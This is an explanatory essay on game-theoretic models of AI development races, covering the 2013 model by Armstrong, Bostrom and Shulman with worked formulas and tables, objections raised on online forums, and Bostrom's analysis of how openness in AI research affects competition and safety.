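# Models of AI development races and the strategic effects of openness

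## What the two papers asked and the ideas they use

In an AI race, developers or states compete to be the first to build a very capable AI, and they can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The first such system may give its owner a very large advantage, but if its builders were careless, it may also do very large damage to everyone, including the owner. Researchers study these races mostly with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A related question is whether AI developers should publish their research. Publishing spreads its benefits and lets outsiders check it, but also helps rivals catch up.

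The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published an early paper on each question. The one on races, *Racing to the Precipice*, is an eight-page technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from October 2013. They imagined several teams competing to build the first AI. They took the possibility that advanced AI is dangerous from earlier writers rather than arguing for it, assumed that a disaster becomes more likely the more the winning team has skimped on precautions, and worked out which conditions push teams to skimp. The journal *AI and Society* published the model in 2016 under the same title.

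Bostrom wrote the paper on openness alone, within months of the founding of OpenAI. In its founding statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. An argument followed, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described a split within both the AI safety community and the wider public. Many people feared that one company would determine the values of a general AI, and many others feared what bad actors would do with its source code. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, knew of no academic work that addressed openness directly, and aimed only to introduce the relevant considerations and form some view of their weight. Armstrong commented on the manuscript, Shulman helped with several parts of it, and the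 three founders of the AI company DeepMind also sent comments. Bostrom (2017) is the version in the journal *Global Policy*, which accepted it in November 2016 and published it the following February.

### Trading safety for speed

Suppose two equally capable companies are each a few months from finishing an AI system that would transform the economy. Each could spend those months testing its system and building controls for it, but knows that the other could skip the tests and launch first.

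Some invented numbers make the problem exact. A careful company never causes a disaster. A company that hurries causes one time in five. If both behave alike, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one hurries, that one is sure to win. Count a company's own success as 1 and a disaster as 0 for both companies, since the disaster spares nobody. What remains is the value a company puts on its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues call the relevant quantity enmity (e): how much a team loses if a rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The rival's success is therefore worth 1 − e. One company can then expect the following payoffs:

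| | Both are careful | Only this company hurries | Only the rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Enmity 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

At enmity 1, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, hurrying gives an expected payoff of 0.80 instead of 0.50, and against a hurrying rival, 0.40 instead of 0. So both companies hurry and can expect 0.40 each, although each would have had 0.50 if both had been careful. Each still wins half the time, but they now face a one-in-five chance of disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome for real companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same.

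Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both companies dislike this one, but a company that becomes careful alone loses the race, so they can escape only by becoming careful together. Similarly, when the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* describes each team as taking "the correct amount of safety precautions", it means the amount that is best for that team given what its rivals are doing, which may be terrible for the world.

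In the lower row, where enmity is 0.2, a company that hurries while its rival is careful lowers its payoff from 0.90 to 0.80, so mutual care is stable. With these numbers, that holds as long as enmity is below 0.4. Mutual haste is stable too, because a company that slows down alone lowers its payoff from 0.72 to 0.64. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much richer model. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

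They open with a public exchange from January 2026 that fits the second case. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both were answering a hypothetical question, so their answers are better evidence of what they say they want than of what they would do.

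The 2013 model has the same structure, but each team can pick any safety level (s) from 0, meaning no precautions, to 1, meaning full precautions. If a team wins, its s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium without calculating it. One team would trim its precautions slightly, the others would respond by trimming theirs, and this would continue until no team gained from another cut.

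### What teams know and what developers publish

How far a team is willing to cut safety precautions depends partly on what it knows about its own capability and its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own, and with public information, every team knows everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the real position in 2013, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, and so could not tell how capable they were. They were surprised to find that the race was safest when teams had no information.

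Openness covers more than public information about capabilities. By default, Bostrom uses the word to mean the prompt public release of source code, algorithms and scientific insights. But he treats openness as having several dimensions, because a developer can also be more or less open about its data, safety techniques, capabilities, or goals and plans. In 2016 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their research at conferences and sometimes released the code. Bostrom called this a high degree of openness but not the maximum, which might involve permanent webcams and microphones in the laboratory. Krakovna made a simpler distinction between technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. The distinction matters because a company can publish its safety plans while keeping its algorithms secret.

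Bostrom judges the long-term effects of openness against two problems. The control problem is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. A policy can help with one problem and worsen the other. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, defended wide access to AI on the ground that it would keep a small group from holding all the power. That argument addresses the political problem but not the control problem. The race model mostly leaves out the political problem. In the model, disaster comes from a failure of precautions, and a project that avoids disaster counts as a success whatever the winner does with the AI. It represents the politics of the outcome only through enmity, which is how much the other teams dislike losing.

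### How an AI race differs from other races

Armstrong and colleagues called their subject an "arms race", and the phrase is still used, but the comparison is loose. In the arms races that political scientists have mostly modelled, states build more of the weapons they already know how to make. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that the main dangers of those races are war and wasted money. In a race for a new technology, developing and using the technology can itself cause harm, and a state has much more control over that risk than over whether war breaks out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that scholars often speak of a "technology race" instead.

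The atomic bomb programme of the Second World War is the usual precedent. As Emery-Xu and colleagues tell it, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that the danger was improbable, but some worry lasted until after the first test in 1945. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. As a developer, it had to weigh a small chance of universal disaster against the chance that an enemy would build the bomb first.

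Economists have built race models since around 1980, starting with the patent race. In the standard set-up, as described by IPdigIT (2014), a site on the economics of innovation, two or more firms pursue the same invention, and each decides how much to spend on research in the hope of filing the patent first and dominating the market. In most of the early versions, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* concludes that no firm could pull ahead in these models, so every firm competed hard until one made the discovery.

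The loser of a patent race forgoes a prize and has spent money on research that brought it nothing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, identify that duplicated spending as the main social loss in much of this literature. A patent race threatens no one with disaster. In the AI race, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, whichever team caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) stresses that this is an assumption of the 2013 model. It gives each team a stake in its rivals' precautions, which a firm in a patent race has no reason to care about. A team with low enmity may even prefer losing to a careful rival over winning carelessly. A shared hazard also changes the question theorists ask. Fudenberg and Koh, who include one in their model, ask how far firms will push the technology before they stop, whereas patent-race theorists asked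 how hard firms would compete to finish.

### From openness to a closer race

One step in Bostrom's argument connects the two papers. If every developer can use the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expects open research to put more developers near the state of the art and make the last stage of the race tighter. A leader with close rivals cannot pause to finish its safety work without risking its lead.

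Bostrom cites the race model at his sentence about the number of developers near the front. The model takes as given both the number of teams and the capability spread (µ), which sets how far apart their capabilities can lie, so it does not establish that sentence. It supports the next step in his argument by showing that more teams increase the danger in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues examined, and that a smaller spread increases it in all of them. The claim that openness produces a closer race rests on Bostrom's own reasoning about code, computing power and data. Someone could accept the model in full and still doubt that claim, for instance because computing power alone might keep the leaders well ahead.

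He returns to the model in a footnote on openness about capabilities. Knowing what rivals can do might worsen the race even if the disclosure gave no one technical help. So in the model, openness can affect the race in two separate ways, by changing how close the competitors are and how much they know about one another.

### Four kinds of evidence

Work on these questions now includes formal models, informal argument, experiments and the record of what AI companies have done. A formal model can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't establish how probable a disaster is. Anyone can change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that three racing companies would pass through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, a figure taken from a published scenario,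 and calculates that a common rule would extend the period to 69 months. Gan says that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

An argument like Bostrom's can cover more than a model can, including politics, institutions and the motives of researchers. It usually shows the direction of an effect but seldom its size, and when several effects conflict, readers have to judge how much each one matters. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and preliminary.

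*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. The maximum risk varied across three treatments. This design can separate the effect of the risk from the effect of being behind, which nobody can do with real companies. But the participants were not running companies, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas the danger in the 2013 model falls on everyone.

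The conduct of AI developers involves real stakes, which experiments lack, but there is only one history to study. When a company shortens its safety testing, a rival's launch may be the reason, but so may a shortage of money, a change of management or an honest belief that the tests were not useful, and the company's own explanation is not neutral.

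## The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, step by step

### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is the speed it could reach with no precautions, given its staff, money and knowledge. Each team's capability is drawn independently from between 0 and the capability spread µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

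Full precautions therefore lower a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest possible one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps them. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by 3.3 points on average, and a team gains only one point by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues define the winner as the first team to build an AI, even if that AI causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. The payoffs are the same as in the two-company example: 1 for a team's own success, 1 − e for a rival's success and 0 for a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe with probability s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s. A team therefore gains es by winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival. The model excludes values of enmity,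 e, above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

Bostrom described the same model in words in his book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 28* (2015), the host of an online reading group on the book noticed that Bostrom's wording made precautions sound like purely a disadvantage. If they were, no team would take any, even without competition. Teams in the model take some because a team that wins without any is certain to cause a disaster. Each team weighs its chance of winning against the risk of disaster if it wins.

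### How careful each team is

Take first the case in which teams have no information. They all face the same problem, so Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished behind the best of its rivals by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut brings an expected gain of es × ε/µ. It also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and now it wins with a slightly more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

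es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If this exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5. A team that lowered s to 0.49 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01, a gain worth 0.005, but it would lose the same amount through the extra danger.

With private information, a team knows its own capability, x, and can choose its safety accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to destroy some of its own capability. A team of capability x then wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety now overtakes more rivals than before. Teams slightly more capable than this one are also slightly more careful, so their scores lie closer together than their capabilities do. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability,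 a cut of ε carries a team past rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. Setting the gain from the cut equal to its cost gives, after some cancelling,

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′).

A straight line solves this equation. If s = kx, then s′ = k, and so e(n − 1)k = 1 − k. Hence k = 1/(en − e + 1), and a team of capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

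With public information, everyone can see that the most capable team has a lead of Δ over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ, whereas by letting the leader win it expects (1 − e)s. The runner-up is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so es = Δ and s = Δ/e.

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would undercut it and win. The leader has no reason to be less careful, because it is already winning. Less capable teams would have to cut precautions even further to win, so only the runner-up matters. Once the lead is at least e, the leader can take full precautions. For example, at enmity 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.6. The runner-up could win with s just under 0.3, but it values the leader's success at half its own, and half of 0.6 is also 0.3, so it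 gains nothing by undercutting.

### From safety levels to disaster risk

Disaster risk is the average of 1 − s for the winning team over all the capabilities that chance might produce. With no information there is nothing to average, because every team chooses the same s. With private information, Armstrong and colleagues multiply the risk at each capability x by the likelihood that the winner has that capability, nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ, and integrate. With public information they do the same for each possible lead, whose likelihood is n(µ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. The results are:

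| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Disaster risk, smaller µ | Disaster risk, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Two averages help in reading the column for smaller µ. On average, the most capable of n teams has capability nµ/(n + 1) and leads the next team by µ/(n + 1). As long as no team reaches full precautions, the average safety level is one of these figures divided by the denominator in the matching safety formula.

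Consider two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and the risk is 0. With private information, en − e + 1 is 2, so the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 1/3. With public information it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The same formulas give the following risks for other races:

| Teams | Enmity e | Spread µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
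| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.187 |

Nobody has measured µ or e for a real race, so only comparisons between rows or columns mean much. The zeros appear because the model defines full precautions as ones that make a disaster impossible, and no real developer has such precautions to take. A reader of the 2013 report suspected that the zeros came from an approximation, since Armstrong and colleagues ignore effects of order ε², but the equilibrium is exact.

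### What the teams lose by racing

Before anyone knows its capability, each team has the same 1/n chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* derives from this that a team's expected utility is the average safety level multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n, where the first term represents the team's own success and the second a rival's. The multiplier doesn't depend on anyone's choice of safety level, so each team's expected utility is proportional to average safety and is highest when all teams choose s = 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each could then expect 0.50, compared with 0.33 in the private-information equilibrium and 0.29 in the public one. With two teams, private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, each can expect 0.17 out of a possible 0.75.

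Despite the cuts in safety, the most capable team wins in all three equilibria, just as it would if every team took full precautions (s = 1). So even after the teams learn their capabilities, none would be worse off if they all returned to s = 1. The winner would be more likely to succeed, and the losers would also benefit unless e = 1, in which case they get nothing either way.

Without enforcement, such a return would not last whenever the lead is smaller than e, because the runner-up would expect 1 − e if it stayed careful and almost 1 − Δ if it undercut the leader. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would move teams away from the Nash equilibrium, and think them most useful where µ is low, but they don't model enforcement.

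### Capability spread and enmity

A larger spread of capabilities (µ) lowers the risk in all three cases, except where the risk is already zero. When capabilities differ widely, a team gains little by reducing its precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal and a tiny reduction decides the race, so in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ, which depends mostly on the technology. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

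Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case. With two teams and µ = 2, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 0.33 to 0.19 under private information and from 0.42 to 0.23 under public information. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do more about enmity than about µ. They propose building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects, and agreeing on common aims.

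Sharing discoveries may also bring the teams' capabilities closer together, as Bostrom later expected of open research, which would lower µ as well as e. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman don't discuss this effect. With no information or public information, the risk depends only on the ratio µ/e, so halving both changes nothing. For example, two teams at e = 1 and µ = 2 face a risk of 0 with no information and 0.42 with public information, and the risks are the same at e = 0.5 and µ = 1. With private information, the same change raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.56. On these formulas, sharing makes a race safer only if it reduces hostility by a larger proportion than it reduces the differences between the teams, and with private information it must reduce hostility by a larger proportion still.

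The windfall clause is another way to lower enmity. Developers who sign it promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If every firm pledges all such profits, each gets the same payoff whoever wins, so none has a reason to race, and all take full precautions. Whether firms would sign depends on how much less they value donated money than their own profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* measures this discount on the same scale as enmity and finds that two firms with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 would gain by signing a full pledge if the discount is 0.4 or lower. Firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. The paper acknowledges, however, that the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

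### More teams, and more information

With public information, each extra team raises the risk because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. With no information, extra teams raise the risk once µ/(en) falls below 1. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, that takes 13 teams.

Adding teams can lower the risk only when capabilities are private information. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five still raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72, but at µ = 6 it lowers the risk from 0.021 to 0.005. More rivals make a team of any given capability less careful, because en − e + 1 rises from 1.5 to 3. But the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and with private information more capable teams take more care. At µ = 1 the winner's average capability rises only from 0.67 to 0.83, which is too little to offset the doubling of en − e + 1.

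At µ = 6, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5 in a two-team race or 3 in a five-team race, and there is danger only if every team falls below that level. The chance of this is (1.5/6)², or 1 in 16, with two teams and (3/6)⁵, or 1 in 32, with five. The average risk when it happens is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, which gives the overall risks in the table, 1/48 and 1/192. At this level of enmity, the two risk curves cross at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is roughly 5 per cent. Five teams are safer than two only above that µ, where the risk is already fairly low.

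Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful step. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could be made to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and their own, "the more the danger increases". This is true of the step from no information to either private or public information. A team that knows nothing has to consider that it may be ahead, in which case cutting safety would risk a disaster in a race it was going to win anyway. With public information, the runner-up knows it will lose unless it cuts safety. A weak team with private information is in nearly the same position.

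The abstract is wrong, or at least too general, about the step from private to public information, as the body of the paper shows. At e = 1 and µ up to 1, the two risks are equal, because the winner's average capability is n times its average lead, and its safety level is its capability divided by n under private information and simply its lead under public information. With public information, halving e doubles the winner's safety level. With private information and two teams, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the divisor only from 2 to 1.5, and it can never go below 1. So for two teams at e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 0.67 with public information and 0.78 with private information. Public information is safer at every enmity below 1, as long as µ is no larger than e.

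Teams with private information remain reckless even when they hardly mind losing, because their weaker rivals are less careful than they are. If a team took more precautions, it might lose to one of these rivals, so it cuts corners partly to keep an even more careless team from winning.

At larger spreads, private information becomes safer again. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information, a dangerous winner then requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, it requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams and e = 0.5, private information becomes safer when µ exceeds about 1.7. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a later model with private and public cases, likewise finds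 that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce or increase the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage teams to reveal more where spread and enmity are low, and to keep their knowledge to themselves where either is higher. They expect to have little influence over how much teams reveal, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, they added that the work suggests ways to make AI development safer, "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

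### Early objections

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, debated the report in *A model of AI development* (2013) and *AI arms race* (2017). Many of their objections concerned the rule that precautions only slow a team down. One commenter in 2013 complained that the model included the money a company saves by skimping on safety but not the reputation it loses through accidents, and pointed out that car makers fit air bags. The commenter suspected that the omission served people who wanted to raise the alarm. Another replied that a company can also protect its reputation by hiding its accidents, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl.

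Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, made a broader version of the point in *Superintelligence 28*. He argued that many AI researchers seem to care about safety, that customers may prefer ethical companies, and that an AI that works closely with people for long periods may need to be safe to be useful at all. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and valued it mainly for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. A member of the reading group replied that policy should focus on cases where developers' incentives conflict with everyone else's, since the other cases will resolve without intervention.

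That reply is a fair guide to where effort should go, but it doesn't show that the conflict is common or severe. The model can accommodate a mild form of Brundage's objection. If safety work restored half the speed it took away, full precautions would lower a team's score by half a point instead of one, which has the same effect as doubling µ. The race would become safer, but it would work in the same way. The race to cut precautions would disappear only if they didn't slow teams down at all.

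Other objections concerned time, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and keeps it until somebody wins. A commenter in 2017 pointed out that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt that teams become more dangerous when they learn their own capability, but not to doubt the separate claim about learning their rivals' capability. The objection is a good one, because a developer that finds itself close to a very powerful AI learns about the danger and its own strength at the same time, while in the model it learns only about its strength. In 2013 a reader had asked what would happen over several rounds, with each team's choices revealing its beliefs. Theorists have since built multi-round models, and Gan notes that in one of them hidden capabilities make it harder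 for firms to keep to a slower pace. Gan still cites the 2013 model for its account of how the value of arriving first weakens safety incentives.

In the earlier two-company example, where each company could only be careful or hurry, low enmity allowed both a careful outcome and a reckless one. This resembles a well-known model of bank runs, in which either everyone leaves their money in the bank or everyone rushes to withdraw it. In the 2013 model, a team can cut its precautions by as little as it likes. Between two almost equal teams, a tiny cut is enough to win and adds almost no danger, so mutual care breaks down at any enmity above 0. It therefore matters a good deal whether real developers can trim safety so finely or have to decide on whole tests and whole months of delay.

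One commenter worried less about companies' motives than about whether they understood the risk. A company might let its researchers work without safeguards while a separate team prepared emergency switches, and sincerely believe it had the risk under control. But in the model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues had listed uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement, along with imprecise information about capabilities and varying enmity between teams.

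In 2017 another reader objected that nothing in the model was specific to AI, and that it could as easily apply to bioengineering or a superweapon. A commenter who appears to be Armstrong replied that those technologies lack the property that the winner takes everything and a failure ruins everyone. The reader pointed out that the model's payoffs are less extreme than that, since losers still get 1 − e. The commenter then conceded that the model could fit many problems, but maintained that AI would fit it more naturally than most. This is a minor concession, because the report's introduction already offers the model for other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

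Another commenter extended the advice on merging and concluded that everyone should hope for a monopoly rich enough to hire most AI researchers and buy the smaller groups. In this model, a single team would indeed take full precautions because it would have nobody to race. But the model mostly leaves out the political problem, so it can't show that a monopoly would be good overall.

The most technical criticism came in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a post its author worked out largely with Nuño Sempere. It starts with two equally rich players who divide their resources between capabilities and safety, and whichever spends more on capabilities wins. The player who is behind can win by spending slightly more than the other on capabilities, giving up almost no safety, so both keep cutting safety to get ahead. This happens because a small change in spending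 turns certain defeat into certain victory. It doesn't depend on how much the players dislike each other, as long as each prefers its own success at all.

If luck also plays a part, extra spending only improves a player's odds. The post derives a condition for this case. A player should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

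Suppose that moving some staff would cut the chance of a safe AI by 10 per cent and raise the chance of winning by 20 per cent. The move is worthwhile only if the player's loss from a rival's victory would be more than half the value of its own victory. Against an equally careful rival, that loss is the enmity e. Against a much more careful rival, it can be negative, and then the player should move resources toward safety instead. The post also tried the case of a reckless rival that was likely to win, but a commenter found a mistake in its algebra. With the mistake corrected, a player in that example should push harder if its chance of winning is below one in four, however reckless the rival is.

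A comparison with the 2013 paper, made after the post was written, showed that the paper's model is a special case of the post's, with the same sudden jump, and that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities partly smooths the jump out. The formulas confirm this. With no information, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly, and putting the 2013 assumptions into the post's condition gives s = µ/(en) again. With public information, the jump returns in full, and the runner-up can turn certain defeat into certain victory. One commenter preferred this explanation of the information result to the original one, and argued that such jumps are rare in reality because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a great deal. If so, letting teams know somewhat more about each other is probably not a problem.

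In 2013, one reader welcomed the result as an answer to people who complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, was too secretive. The model only partly supports this defence of secrecy. In its safest case, teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', and a team can't bring that about by keeping secrets. Secrecy can only turn a race with public information into one with private information, which lowers the risk when the spread is large and raises it when spread and enmity are both low. The information in the model also concerns only how capable the teams are. An institute that withholds its algorithms is withholding something else, which could affect the risk in this model only by changing µ, e or the number of teams.

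## Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI development

### Spreading techniques and paying for new ones

Bostrom begins with the near future, partly because some developers consider only that period. If a company releases algorithms it already has, more people can use them, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. He expects the gain to be positive but small, since so much AI research was already public in 2016.

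Over a period long enough for new research to reach the market, openness also affects how much research gets funded. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter describe a trade-off. A company with a monopoly on an idea charges more for it, so fewer people benefit, but the prospect of that monopoly gives companies a reason to look for the idea. If a law or a professional custom pushed every AI developer to publish, existing techniques would spread faster, but companies might spend less on finding new ones.

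Companies would still have some reasons to invest in research. A company that does original research keeps its staff skilled enough to use what others discover, which economists call absorptive capacity. Copying takes time and effort, so a company may have an idea to itself for a while even after publishing it. The company may also own a complementary asset, something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Its rivals can copy the method, but the company still has the ore in its own mine. A software firm can similarly give away a program and sell technical support for it. Researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputations. Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open.

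A general rule would also save some money, because companies would no longer have to negotiate over one another's patents and fewer of them would unknowingly repeat each other's work. Bostrom concludes that nobody can say in general whether such a rule would speed up AI progress or slow it down. If it slowed progress only slightly, people might still be better off because they would get existing software cheaply, but a large slowdown would outweigh that benefit.

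Bostrom treats a developer's voluntary decision to publish separately from compulsory openness because it mostly doesn't change other companies' incentives. They keep their patents and trade secrets and can also use what the open developer releases. But he cites a growth model by the economist Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, free innovation displaces so much commercial research that growth falls. His best guess is that voluntary openness speeds progress, especially when the research is theoretical or improves methods rather than products. He leaves the effect of compulsory openness undecided.

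*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats a developer's degree of openness as a competitive choice and examines how official guidelines change it. The developer can also release an AI model that is partly open but falls short of the threshold for open source. Bostrom's discussion of a general rule doesn't cover this response, which matters to regulators who hope a rule will produce full openness.

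Bostrom thinks faster AI progress is desirable in the near and medium term. He notes that self-driving vehicles might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, and he cites a forecast of economic gains worth trillions of dollars. He expects job losses to resemble those from earlier automation, after which people eventually became much richer. He would not want anyone to publish the code for autonomous weapons, but basic AI research has so many uses that a developer can't release it for the harmless ones alone. These judgments rest largely on extending past economic trends, which he thinks are a reasonable guide until AI becomes far more capable.

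### Faster development

For the long term, Bostrom considers AI at or above human level and asks how openness would affect the control problem and the political problem. If openness speeds up development, the world has less time to solve either.

Bostrom doubts that open research would help safety work as much as other AI work, because safety researchers would probably share most of their results anyway and so have less to gain from extra openness. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. In 2016 he thought the safety field was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole. If that growth would continue regardless, a slower arrival of advanced AI would give safety's share of the work more time to rise.

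The earlier arrival of superintelligent AI could also be beneficial if the AI is safe enough itself and reduces other existential risks, such as those from nuclear war or synthetic biology. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

Bostrom gives these effects little weight. He expects a modest increase in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

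### A closer race

Bostrom gives much more weight to the possibility that open research would leave the leader with close rivals. For example, developers may be able to build and test a control method only after the AI itself works. If this takes six months, a leader nine months ahead can finish the control work and still launch first. But if the lead is only two months, a rival will have a working AI four months before the leader's controls are ready.

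The more rivals the leader has, the less likely it is that all of them will stop to add safeguards too. If each rival within six months of the leader has a one-in-ten chance of going ahead without safeguards, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three rivals, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but Bostrom describes the same pattern. A large group of competitors probably includes a reckless one, and also finds it harder to agree on restraint.

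In his other case, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so its disadvantage continues after launch. If a rival launches an unsafe system on similar computers six months after the leader launches a safe one, the rival's system can match all the leader's work in less than two days. The six-month lead therefore helps little unless the leader uses it to find a faster safe design or to reach an agreement that stops anyone from launching the unsafe kind. A large coalition with far more computing power than anyone else might also be able to manage with the slower system for a while.

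The 2013 race model resembles the six-month case because precautions in the model only delay a team. The model has no counterpart to the slow AI because its race ends as soon as someone builds the first system.

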